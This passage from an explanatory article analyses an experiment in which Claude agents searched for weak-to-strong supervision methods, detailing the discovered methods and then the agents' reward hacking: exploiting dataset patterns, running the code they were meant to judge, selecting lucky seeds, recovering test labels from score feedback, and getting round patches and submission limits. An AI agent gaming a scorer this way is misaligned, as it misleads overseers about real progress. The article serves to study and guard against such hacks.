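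The third comparison was between ways of choosing the next idea. An evolutionary search selects methods by their PGR and alters them to make new ones. It can maintain diversity by favouring neglected families even when their scores are low, but because it judges each method's results only by the score, it may abandon a line of research that an agent would continue after reading the training log. Wen and colleagues expect the agents' advantage to grow as language models get better at planning and analysing experiments, since a fixed selection rule would not benefit.

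The researchers also tried three ways for agents to learn from one another's findings: a database they could search by keyword, a remote search tool for more open-ended requests, and copies of all the findings in each agent's own sandbox. The local copies worked best. Even with the more flexible search tool, agents mostly typed keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. With local copies, they could browse and come across useful results by accident.

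Chen and colleagues later tested the value of sharing by removing the forum from a team working on sycophancy. The share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature survey lowered this share from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures differed by about six points, as much as the apparent effect of the forum.

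## How did the methods the agents found work, and were they new?

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods step by step, with PGRs on chat preference from 0.62 to 0.93. They chose methods they found interesting, so these aren't necessarily the five best. All five are ways to train the student when many of the teacher's labels are wrong and there are no correct labels to show which. The simplest method relies on the teacher's confidence in its labels, while the one that scored 0.93 relies mostly on the student's existing knowledge.

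The teacher labels each pair of responses, A and B, with the probability that A is better, such as 0.8. Researchers call this a soft label. The student learns to give the same kind of probability.

### Starting with the teacher's most confident labels

The agents reached 0.68 by changing only the order in which the student sees the data. They called this method an MDL curriculum. A curriculum is a training schedule that usually goes from easier examples to harder ones. The student first makes two passes through the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident. It then makes three passes through all the examples at half the learning rate, so that each update changes the model less.

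The confident half should contain fewer wrong labels, so the student can learn roughly the right rule before it trains on the rest. The smaller updates then let it learn from the harder examples without losing that rule. The schedule also gives the confident half more weight, because the student trains on each confident example five times and each of the others three times. If a pass at half the learning rate counts as half a pass, the totals are 3.5 and 1.5. A single training run that gave the confident labels a little over twice the weight of the others might therefore work about as well, but Wen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

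MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the explanation and the data. The agents reasoned that labels the teacher is sure of follow regular patterns and so can be described briefly. However, the method sorts examples by the teacher's confidence without ever calculating a description length, so it would run the same way without the theory.

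### Keeping labels that fit the student's representations

The overlap density method, which scored 0.75, also trains on half of the examples, but it uses the student to help choose them. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings. The method takes an embedding of every example from the untrained student and scores the example on four signals:

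- how well a simple classifier, trained only on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the embedding
- what share of the examples with the most similar embeddings have the same label
- how close those neighbouring examples are, with a higher score in well-populated regions
- whether the teacher is moderately confident, with the highest score when it gives one response a probability of about 0.89

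The agents included the last signal on the theory that a teacher that is almost certain may be using a shortcut, while one whose confidence is close to 50% is guessing. To make the four signals comparable, the method expresses each in standard deviations from its average. It then adds them with different weights, and the student trains on the half of the examples with the highest totals, balanced between the two possible labels.

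This procedure should remove many scattered errors, because a wrong label will often differ from the labels of similar examples. It is less likely to remove systematic errors. If the teacher regularly prefers longer responses, and the student's embeddings reflect length, a classifier can easily predict the resulting wrong labels, and neighbouring examples will share them. Only the preference for moderate confidence makes the procedure less likely to keep such labels, and only when the teacher is very confident in them.

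### Softening labels that the student doesn't seem to learn

In the epiplexity method, which scored 0.62, the student trains on every example but with some labels made less definite. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is a recent measure of how much structure a learner can extract from data. The method has four steps:

1. Split the training examples into two halves. One copy of the student learns from the teacher's labels on the first half and then labels the second, while another copy does the reverse. Every example now has an "out-of-fold" label, from a model that never saw the teacher's label for it.
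2. Train a further copy on all the new labels, and record how far its loss falls on each example between its first and last encounters with that example.
3. Treat the labels with the smallest falls as noise. The bottom 40% move towards 0.5, and those at the very bottom move furthest.
4. Train a fresh student on all the examples with the adjusted labels.

Moving labels towards 0.5 is called label smoothing, and its formula is:

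new label = (1 − ε) × old label + ε × 0.5

For the top 60% of examples, ε is 0 and the label doesn't change. For the rest, the published pseudocode implies that ε grows with the square of the distance below the 40th percentile. At the 10th percentile, ε would be (1 − 0.10/0.40)², or about 0.56, which would turn a label of 0.9 into about 0.68. At the 30th percentile, the same label would fall only to about 0.88.

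A small fall in loss can mean that a label conflicts with everything else the model has learned, which is what the agents wanted to detect. But it can also mean that the example was easy from the start and had little loss to remove. A large model can also memorize a wrong label over several passes, producing a large fall. The method may therefore soften some good labels and keep some bad ones, which could be one reason it scored below the much simpler curriculum.

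### Weighing the teacher's label against the student's opinion

The EM posterior method, which scored 0.78, uses the student's own preferences as evidence about what each label should be. Before any training, it presents each pair of responses to the student in several prompt wordings and in both orders (for example, three wordings and two orders make six versions) and compares the probabilities that the student gives to the answers "A" and "B". These comparisons yield a prior, π, the probability that A is better before the teacher's label is taken into account.

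The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example. It treats the teacher as a noisy channel, an engineering term for a line that sometimes garbles a message. The correct label goes in, and the teacher's label, which may be wrong, comes out. Two rates describe the channel. TPR, the true positive rate, is the probability that the teacher picks A when A is better, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on the example x:

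TPR(x) = σ(a·f(x) + a₀)

FPR(x) = σ(b·f(x) + b₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and f(x) is a list of four features: the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varied between versions of the prompt, and whether the teacher and student agree. The method has to learn the weights a and b and the constants a₀ and b₀ without correct labels. It chooses the values that make the teacher's actual labels as probable as possible, using

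P(teacher picks A) = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Once it has the rates, it combines them with the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the teacher picked A, then

P(A is better) = (TPR × π) ÷ [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

In an invented example, the teacher has picked A. On examples like this one, it picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The student leans towards B, with a prior of 0.30 for A. The updated probability of A, called the posterior, is (0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.21 / 0.49, or about 0.43. The teacher's label has raised the probability of A, but the student will still train on a label that slightly favours B.

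If the teacher were more reliable, picking A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better, the posterior would be 0.79, and the student would train on a label that clearly favours A. If the teacher picked A half the time whichever response was better, its label would carry no information, and the posterior would stay at 0.30.

The method next sharpens the confident posteriors, softens the uncertain ones, and trains the student on them. It then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, calculates new posteriors, and trains again. This alternation between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model is called expectation–maximization, or EM. The final student answers test questions in the ordinary way, without the teacher.

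Without correct labels, the method can't always determine whether the student or the teacher is wrong when they disagree. If the student wrongly prefers confident-sounding responses and the teacher doesn't, the fit may treat the teacher as unreliable and replace good labels with bad ones. The agreement feature is also questionable because it depends on the teacher's label. The channel therefore uses a label to help predict that same label, which a proper probability model would not do. The method still scored well on chat preference, but its posteriors may not be accurate probabilities.

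### Training on consistency

The method with the highest published score, 0.93, combines a probe of the student's internal activations with a form of training that uses no labels. The probe comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns, lead author of the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, and others introduced in 2022. They showed a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. The probe minimizes

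[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.1, the two terms sum to 0.01, compared with 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. Burns and his co-authors hoped this would find a "truth direction", a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones.

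The agents used the same pair of responses in both orders instead of "yes" and "no". If a probe gives the first response a 0.9 probability of being better, then when the order is reversed, it should give the response that now comes first a probability of 0.1. The method trains a probe on each layer of the student and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Such a probe divides the examples into two groups but doesn't show which group means "A is better". The method chooses whichever reading agrees with the teacher's labels more often, and even a poor teacher is good enough for this. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the probe 80%, with unrelated errors, the correct reading agrees with the teacher on 56% of examples and the reversed one on 44%. With a thousand examples, chance would almost never reverse that difference.

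The probe also helps identify reliable labels. In the same invented case, the teacher and probe agree on 56% of examples and are both right on 48%, so when they agree, they are right about 86% of the time (48 ÷ 56). The method therefore resamples the training data to favor examples on which they agree. Each example's weight is the higher of their two confidences if they agree, and a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree. The student makes one pass through this sample, learning from the teacher's soft labels and seeing each pair in both orders.

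After that pass, training continues without labels by means of an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trying out random changes. Ordinary training calculates in which direction each weight should move. Here the method adds a small random change δ to some of the student's weights to make one variant, and subtracts the same change to make another. It gives both variants a fitness score on 200 unlabelled training examples, then moves the weights θ towards the better variant:

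θ ← θ + α × (F₊ − F₋) ÷ (2s) × δ

F₊ and F₋ are the two fitness scores, α controls the size of the step, and s is the typical size of the random changes. The fitness is an average, over the 200 examples, of

(1 − |p − p′|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and p′ is its probability that A is better when B comes first. The first factor is high when the order makes little difference, and the second is high when the student is confident. A student that gives 0.9 and 0.8 has a fitness of 0.72 on that example. One that favours whichever response comes first, giving 0.9 and 0.1, gets only 0.16, and one that gives 0.5 both times gets 0.

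Fitness doesn't depend on whether the student is right. A student that always confidently preferred the longer response would score almost perfectly, because swapping the order of the two responses doesn't change which is longer. The method relies on the earlier training to start the student close to the intended rule, then makes its judgements firmer and more consistent.

The agents repeated the whole procedure with 16 random seeds. At test time, each of the 16 students answers every question in both orders. For each question, the method discards the highest and lowest 15% of the answers, about two students' answers at each end, and averages the rest.

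An average of many models is usually more accurate than a single model, but Wen and colleagues don't describe averaging for the ceiling. If the ceiling is a single model that sees each question in one order, part of the 0.93 comes from steps that weren't used for the ceiling. In the pseudocode, each of the other four methods ends with a single student, so the lack of averaging may also explain some of the gap between their scores and 0.93. Measuring the ceiling with 16 averaged models would show how much difference averaging makes.

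### How much did the teacher contribute?

The five methods use the teacher's labels to different degrees. The table starts with the method that relies on them most.

| Method | PGR | What the teacher's labels do | What the student adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Supply all training labels and decide the order | Nothing beyond ordinary training |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Supply all training labels | Embeddings that help choose which half to use |
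| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Train the first two copies of the student | New labels, and a measure of which to soften |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Serve as evidence, weighted by estimated reliability | A prior that can outweigh the teacher's label |
| CCS and evolution strategy | 0.93 | Settle the reading of the probe and supply labels for one pass | The choice of examples and the goal of all later training |

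Apart from the epiplexity method, scores rise as the student's own knowledge matters more. Five hand-picked cases can only suggest this pattern, especially since the top method also averages 16 models. A more direct test would be to run the top method with a much less accurate teacher. If the PGR, still calculated against the original teacher, barely fell, most of the improvement must have come from the student.

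*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that on some tasks, several methods that use only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model have matched ordinary training on correct labels. That would be a PGR of about 1 with no weak labels. The paper attributes these results to coherence, which means that a model's answers to different questions are likely when taken together. It proves that training for coherence works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. The fitness score in the agents' top method rewards a simple kind of coherence between two versions of one question.

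On chat preference, though, the human-tuned baseline for unsupervised elicitation, which used only the student's own answers, scored no more than 0.23. Either the student needed some help from the teacher, or the baseline made poor use of what the student knew. Methods that depend on the student's knowledge should also do worse where the student knows less, and one of the agents' methods failed on coding, apparently for this reason.

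### Which method scored 0.97?

The five published methods don't include the one behind the headline result. Wen and colleagues say their best method also worked on math and coding, but they don't name it. SourcePulse and *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, two summaries of the released code, list the human-tuned baselines but none of the agents' methods.

The 0.97 method could be a refined version of the one that scored 0.93, or something quite different. Anthropic says in its shorter account that it tried the agents' "most effective method" on Claude Sonnet 4, but this doesn't settle the question, because Wen and colleagues identify the method in that trial as the EM posterior, which scored 0.78.

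The difference between 0.93 and 0.97 is small enough to come from variation between random seeds. Without a description of the winning method, nobody can check whether it also averaged many models or how much it depended on the teacher.

### Is overlap density an alien idea?

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple but call some "alien", giving overlap density as the example. They also suggest that agents could discover ideas that people would not have considered. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had described an idea called overlap density 16 months earlier, for the same problem. It used the term for the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn.

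For example, a teacher that labels film reviews might recognize plain insults such as "terrible" but not sarcasm. If a review contains both, the teacher will usually label it correctly because of the insult. A student trained on such reviews can learn that the sarcasm also signals a negative opinion, and can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no plain insult. Reviews with only insults don't teach the student about sarcasm, and the teacher's labels on reviews with only sarcasm are too unreliable to help. In this account, how well the student learns the hard pattern depends on the number of overlapping examples, which contain both patterns, rather than the size of the dataset.

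To find the overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. They then search the rest for examples whose embeddings align closely with that of a low-confidence example. They use the result mainly to decide which of several data sources to collect more examples from.

The agents' method selects labels that look clean judging by the student model, which is an older and more familiar aim. It doesn't identify a low-confidence group or compare other examples with it. An example with only the easy pattern and a correct label could score well on three of the method's four signals, although Shin and colleagues' theory implies that such an example doesn't help the student learn the hard pattern.

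Two of its signals also closely resemble ones that EleutherAI tested in 2024. The researchers used the activations of a strong model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the labels given by a weak one, Qwen1.5 0.5B, which is the same size and generation as the agents' teacher. They made the predictions with a simple classifier and, separately, with the 50 nearest neighbours, then dropped the tenth of the examples where prediction and label disagreed most. Across 21 datasets, this filtering generally did worse than plain weak-to-strong training.

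The agents kept only half of the examples, while EleutherAI kept nine tenths. The agents also made each prediction from other examples only, and added the signals for density and moderate confidence. Any of these changes might explain the better result. But the agents could also adjust their method repeatedly to suit one dataset, while EleutherAI ran a few fixed designs on many datasets. The idea may only work when carefully tuned for each dataset, in which case the agents' 0.75 doesn't contradict EleutherAI's poor results.

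### What was borrowed, and what seems new?

The epiplexity method has an even clearer forerunner in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which was published three months before the agents' results. The paper defines epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, measured as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within those limits. The agents instead used a rough proxy, the fall in loss on a single example. Even the original measure wouldn't show whether a label is correct, because it also counts structure that is irrelevant to the task.

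The first step of the epiplexity method resembles a procedure from Wen and colleagues' 2025 paper on unsupervised elicitation. In its version for large datasets, the procedure has a model label all the examples and splits them into several parts. It then relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the other parts, corrects labels that contradict one another, and repeats the process. The agents started with the teacher's labels instead of the model's own, used only two parts, and ran one round.

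EleutherAI had also tried retraining a student on its own improved labels, which is part of what the EM posterior method does, but its students weren't consistently better after two rounds. The agents' version explicitly models the teacher's errors, which is also an old idea. In 1979, Dawid and Skene used EM to estimate how often individual doctors made mistakes when nobody knew the correct answers. Curricula and evolution strategies are also long established in machine learning.

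The novelty is mostly in the combinations. The 0.93 method is the best candidate for something new, since it uses a CCS probe to choose among a weak teacher's labels and then trains the student on consistency between the two orders. It isn't clear that the evolution strategy was necessary, because the fitness score can be calculated directly from the student's probabilities, so ordinary gradient training could also have raised it. Wen and colleagues report no comparison between the two. The EM posterior method lets the teacher's reliability vary with the student's uncertainty, which is also a sensible adaptation to this problem. An exhaustive search of earlier work might find methods similar to either one.

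Much human research in machine learning also combines known parts, so the fact that the agents did this isn't a reason to dismiss their results. The agents' combinations scored far above the researchers' tuned baselines. Many people knew all the parts but had not published these combinations. But the published cases are better evidence that agents can search through known techniques than that they can come up with ideas humans couldn't.

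Some of the ideas may also have come from the researchers, whose hints about interpretability, reweighting and unsupervised elicitation each closely resemble at least one published method. *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* reports that the released agent takes its proposals from a file of ideas supplied with the code.

The agent probably found the name "epiplexity" in its instructions or in something it read during the search. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, about five months before the epiplexity paper appeared, so the agent is very unlikely to have learned the term in training. Wen and colleagues note that agents record their failures and dead ends by default, and those logs may show where the idea came from.

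## Which shortcuts inflated the score, and by how much could they?

The agents found several ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong supervision, and some of these could have inflated the 0.97 on chat preference. On math and coding, they used patterns in the data or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. These shortcuts can produce very high scores, so the researchers kept those two testbeds out of the search. The agents also exploited the scoring server by choosing lucky random seeds and working out the correct labels of individual test questions. Those methods work on chat preference too, but they probably explain only a modest part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues say they predicted none of these hacks before running the agents.

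### Shortcuts in the math and coding tasks

In math verification, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. According to Anthropic, it then skipped the teacher and told the student to always choose that answer.

Suppose the data contains eight solutions to one problem. Five end with 42, and the others end with 12, 36 and 40. The agent can mark the five as correct and the other three as incorrect without reading the reasoning. This works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so correct solutions agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do.

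Majority voting would have been within the rules if the student had solved each problem many times and compared its own answers, because the method would have used the student's knowledge. Here the knowledge came from whoever wrote the solutions in the dataset. The method didn't use the teacher's labels or require the student to know any mathematics.

The coding data contained a less obvious pattern because several language models had written the programs. The agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs.

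Suppose five models each wrote a fifth of the programs, and the shares of correct programs are 80%, 65%, 50%, 35% and 20%. Half of all the programs are correct, so giving the same answer every time would be right half the time. Without checking whether any program works, an agent could label every program from the two best models as correct and every program from the two worst as incorrect, and guess on the rest. It would be right 68% of the time. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, that is a PGR of 0.40, well above what most of the human baselines reached.

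The agent still has to find out which groups are better, and Wen and colleagues don't explain how it did. The teacher's labels might have been enough. A teacher that is right 60% of the time on every group would label 56% of the best model's programs as correct and 44% of the worst model's, a difference that would be clear over several hundred programs. The teacher would then contribute only an estimate of how good each group is, and neither the teacher nor the student would have judged the individual programs.

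The agents also wrote tests, ran the programs against them and used the results as predictions instead of judging the code. A program's correctness depends largely on whether it passes such tests, so this comes close to reproducing the labels. The predictions relied on the skill of Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the tests and is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter student.

In practice, a sensible programmer would run tests. But weak-to-strong experiments are a rehearsal for situations in which the supervisor has no such check, so using one defeats the purpose. It can also produce scores that look impossible. If the tests gave the right label 96% of the time in the example above, PGR would be 1.8, which would make readers suspicious, but a shortcut that happened to produce 0.9 would look like a success.

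PGR rises in all these cases because the scoring server receives only predictions, and the formula credits the student with any accuracy above the teacher's.

### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed them

Researchers often detect shortcuts by changing the data. For example, an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them will fail on photographs of cows on a beach. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods based on patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, which were supposed to detect such shortcuts.

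The likely reason is that the tests used different problems but data assembled in the same way. AIME problems come from a different source than the training problems, but correct solutions to them still agree with one another. The coding test used harder problems, but if the same language models wrote the programs, each model would keep its recognizable style, and the stronger models would probably still be right more often. Running the code works for any problem.

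A test that exposed these shortcuts would have to break the patterns they rely on. For math, it could include only one solution to each problem, so there would be no most common answer. For coding, it could use programs by models that didn't contribute to the training data, or include equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs by each model. But the researchers would have to know about a pattern before they could design a test to break it.

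### Why the search ran on chat preference

Chat preference offers fewer such shortcuts because there is no program to run and open-ended responses rarely have a final answer an agent could count. Wen and colleagues chose this testbed for the search because it is hard to hack, and they don't name any task shortcut that worked on it.

That resistance is probably limited. If people tend to prefer longer responses, or if one language model wrote most of the preferred ones, an agent could predict many labels without judging quality. The researchers don't report how well simple rules based on such patterns do on their chat test. Scoring a rule such as "choose the longer response" would take minutes and show how much of the performance gap a method could recover from length alone.

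The choice of testbed also did nothing to prevent the scoring shortcuts, which need only a test set with fixed labels and a server that returns a score. All three testbeds used tasks with two possible answers, which are the easiest kind to exploit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that with m possible labels instead of two, inflating a score by the same amount can take on the order of m times as many submissions.

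### Choosing lucky seeds

Training the same method with different random seeds gives students that make slightly different mistakes, and some score better than others. An agent with unlimited submissions can train many students, score them all and keep the best. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent tried many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

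The researchers don't give the number of test questions or the size of the performance gap, so the possible inflation can only be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions, the student's true accuracy is 75%, and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical difference between measured and true accuracy, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0137

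If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points in a student's measured accuracy is 0.07 of the performance gap recovered (PGR). If an agent scores 100 students that are equally good and make independent mistakes, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.17 of PGR, above that student's true accuracy. A student with a true PGR of 0.75 would then appear to have reached 0.92.

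The next table shows how the effect changes with the size of the test set and the number of tries. Each figure is in PGR, for the same accuracy and 20-point performance gap. Halving the gap to 10 points would double every figure.

| Test questions | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
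| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

These figures are upper bounds for a single round of choosing between equally good students, because real students don't make independent mistakes. They start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels, so they get mostly the same questions right. An unusually easy set of test questions raises all their scores together, so the agent can gain from picking the highest scorer only through luck on the questions where the students disagree.

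Two independent students with 75% accuracy would disagree on 37.5% of the questions. If the real students disagreed on only 10%, the best of 100 would look about 0.09 better than it is, instead of 0.17. Le and colleagues measured a variation of 0.72 points between seeds, which gives almost the same figure, since 2.5 times 0.72 is 1.8 points, or 0.09 of a 20-point gap.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found the same effect in image classifiers. Modern classifiers make very similar predictions, and the paper shows in theory and by experiment that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before results become misleading. Real progress is still possible among similar models, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points.

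An agent can also make far more than 100 submissions without a new training run for each one, because it can change the threshold at which a student answers "A" or average the student's predictions with another student's. The table shows that ten times as many submissions add only about 0.05 when there are 1,000 questions.

Repeating the selection over several generations could inflate the score more. If cautious responses happen to be better unusually often in the test set, the seed with the highest score may belong to a student that leans slightly towards caution. When this student labels the training data for the next generation, the new students learn the same leaning, and the agent can again choose the one that scores highest. Luck on individual questions would not be passed on, so each generation would add less inflation than the figure in the table.

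Some of the selected seeds will also have produced students that really are better and would stay better on new questions. But the agent found those students by checking their answers against correct labels, which a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. Anyone who reran the method with a randomly chosen seed should expect a lower score.

Selecting on test results is a common problem in automated research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a task so that the underlying language models would not have seen it before. In this task, a system must classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. A rule might accept a sequence only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

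Both systems used test results to help choose which experiments to report, though neither used the test data during training. They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. Selecting experiments this way inflates the final score, even when no single step looks like cheating.

### Working out test labels from the score

Claude's agents also recovered some of the test labels from changes in PGR, which depends on how many predictions are correct. If an agent changes only one answer, the score rises when the new answer is right and falls when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, either result reveals the correct label. Wen and colleagues found that agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test question and did this for the five most uncertain.

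With 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap, each answer is worth 0.005 of PGR, so correcting five wrong answers adds 0.025. But these were the questions on which the predictions were closest to 50/50, so about half of the answers were probably already right, and the likely gain is only about 0.012.

The technique would be more worrying at a larger scale. In the same example, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.97 takes 148 more correct answers, and an agent could find them one by one on a server that accepts unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues mention only five labels, and they don't say whether this happened on chat preference or how many agents did it.

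An agent can also exploit the scores without working out any particular label. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) cites an earlier result that, in two-way classification, k rounds of feedback on n test questions can raise measured accuracy above true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

For example, suppose someone submits 100 sets of coin-toss answers to 1,000 two-choice questions. The best set will score about 54% by luck. But a majority vote over all the sets, with the answers reversed in every set that scored below 50%, will score about 60%, because each score gives a little information about which answers are right. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time. In the running example, those ten extra points of accuracy would add 0.5 to PGR, far more than choosing the best set could.

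The effect would be smaller for trained students because they agree on most questions, and a vote can change the outcome only where they disagree. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* also notes that more accurate models can be tested more often before they overfit. Still, an agent that averages several students and keeps only those that scored well is using a mild form of the same hack, perhaps without anyone recognizing it.

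The published method that scored 0.93 mostly avoids this problem, because it averages all 16 students instead of choosing among them by score. But the agents could see their scores while they developed the method, so they may have tuned its settings to the test, for example the number of seeds or the share of answers to discard.

### Patches and submission limits

When Wen and colleagues discovered a hack, they tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new and unexpected ways around it. The researchers don't describe the patches, but one of their earlier precautions on the coding data shows why patching is difficult. They had mixed programs from several models to remove clues based on style, and this created the groups that the agents later used.

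Balancing the labels for each model, as the researchers had done for each level of difficulty, would have blocked that shortcut but might have left others. Suppose 80% of the selected programs from model A are correct on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and the percentages are reversed for model B. If each combination of model and difficulty has the same number of programs, half the programs are correct for each model and at each level of difficulty. An agent that knows both the model and the difficulty can still be right 80% of the time. Agents can search through such combinations much faster than researchers can rule them out.

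Limits on submissions also failed unless they were as strict as about ten in total, partly because lucky seeds still inflate the score when an agent has fewer tries. With 1,000 test questions, cutting the number of tries from 100 to 10 reduces the inflation only from 0.17 to 0.11. Recovering the labels of five questions takes only a handful of submissions. An agent can also compare its students on the training data first, for example by how consistent their answers are, and submit only the most promising. A limit strict enough to stop the hacks would also leave most honest experiments without a score.

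Organizers of machine-learning competitions have long faced this problem because contestants can tune their entries to the public leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call the usual remedies, limiting resubmissions and rounding scores, "poorly understood heuristics". Their alternative, the Ladder algorithm, reports a new score only if an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. They prove that this keeps the leaderboard accurate even when contestants adapt their entries to the feedback. It also worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

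With a margin of one percentage point, changing a single answer out of 1,000 would almost never produce a new score, so an agent could learn very little about individual labels. The rule would also make honest research harder, because the agents in this experiment relied on detailed feedback to decide what to try next. Agents would not see improvements of less than 0.05 in PGR, and an agent whose method had failed would not find out how badly.

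The server could also have scored the agents on only half of the test questions during the search, and the researchers could have scored the winning method once on the other half at the end. Hacking the first half wouldn't have revealed any labels from the second. Comparing the two scores would have measured the inflation caused by lucky seeds and recovered labels, but it wouldn't have exposed task shortcuts, which work equally well on both halves.

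In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, agents submitted models instead of predictions, so they couldn't change individual answers. They could still train the same method again in the hope of a better score, and this accounted for most of the cheating the researchers caught.

### Do the hacks invalidate the result?

After describing two hacks, choosing the most common answer on math and running the programs on coding, Anthropic says that hacks like these don't invalidate the results because the researchers detected and disqualified the entries. That defence is convincing for those two hacks, but they matter least to the headline result of 0.97, which came from a search on chat preference, where neither would have been much use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers also disqualified entries that owed their scores to lucky seeds or recovered labels.

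It also doesn't state how many entries they removed. A large share would suggest that the agents often turned to hacks when they stopped making progress, while a few out of hundreds would suggest that most of their work was sound. Wen and colleagues don't give a count either, so we know from the experiment that these hacks happen, but not how often.

It is also unclear how the researchers found the hacks, and some are much easier to find than others. Anyone who reads the code can easily see when it runs tests on the programs it is meant to judge. Recovering labels leaves a series of nearly identical submissions in the server's records, if the server keeps them. But a lucky seed looks like any other number in the final code, and only a record of the seeds the agent tried and rejected would show that the agent had selected it.

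Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help by having a language model judge whether pieces of automated research contained a methodological flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is close to chance for a two-way decision, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The records helped partly because the research systems sometimes created their own data or used only some of the data supplied, without mentioning this in the paper. Wen and colleagues had the agents' findings and code, so they were well placed to investigate. But even with full records, Luo and colleagues' model still misjudged about a quarter of its cases.

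The headline figure of 0.97 is the highest score among many, so a missed hack in the top entry would make it wrong, however many others the researchers had caught. Since a missed hack in a low-scoring entry would not change the figure, they needed to examine only the leading method and its history in detail.

A method's history matters because the agents reused one another's code and findings. One agent might choose a student by its test score and share the labels that student produced, and another might then train on those labels without knowing how the student was chosen. Disqualifying only the first agent's entry would leave the second agent's score partly inflated. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers checked the winning method's history for this problem.

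The best evidence would be a new score for the winning method, using new random seeds and questions that no agent had submitted answers to. Wen and colleagues report no such result for chat preference. They say the agents' methods generalize well to held-out chat data, but the server used that same test set throughout the search. An outside group could run the check on fresh preference data only if it knew which method had won.

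Without that check, the best guide is an estimate of how much the score could have been inflated. The agents improved on the human baseline by 0.74. In the example with 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap, picking the best of 100 independent tries and correcting five labels would together add at most about 0.2, a little over a quarter of that gain. The human baseline may also be slightly inflated, if the two researchers used test scores to choose their settings. That would make the difference between the two scores more reliable than either score alone.

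Choosing the best of 100 tries could produce the whole 0.74 by luck only if the test set were very small or the performance gap very narrow. The test would have to be only about 54 questions long if the gap were 20 points, about 215 if it were 10 points, and about 860 if it were 5 points. Anthropic describes the gap as substantial, and the chat test drew on four datasets, so a test small enough for luck to explain the whole score is unlikely. Repeated selection over generations, or averaging students chosen by their scores, could add more than this calculation allows, but either would have to add a great deal to account for the rest.

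Most of the improvement on chat preference is therefore probably real, at least for this dataset and these two models. The claim that the student almost matched its ceiling is weaker, because a best score of 0.97 is compatible with a true PGR of 0.8. A PGR of 0.8 would still be more than three times the human baseline, but it would leave a fifth of the gap unrecovered. The scores on math and coding are a partial check, because the agents had not searched for methods on those testbeds.

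## Did the methods work on other datasets and other models?

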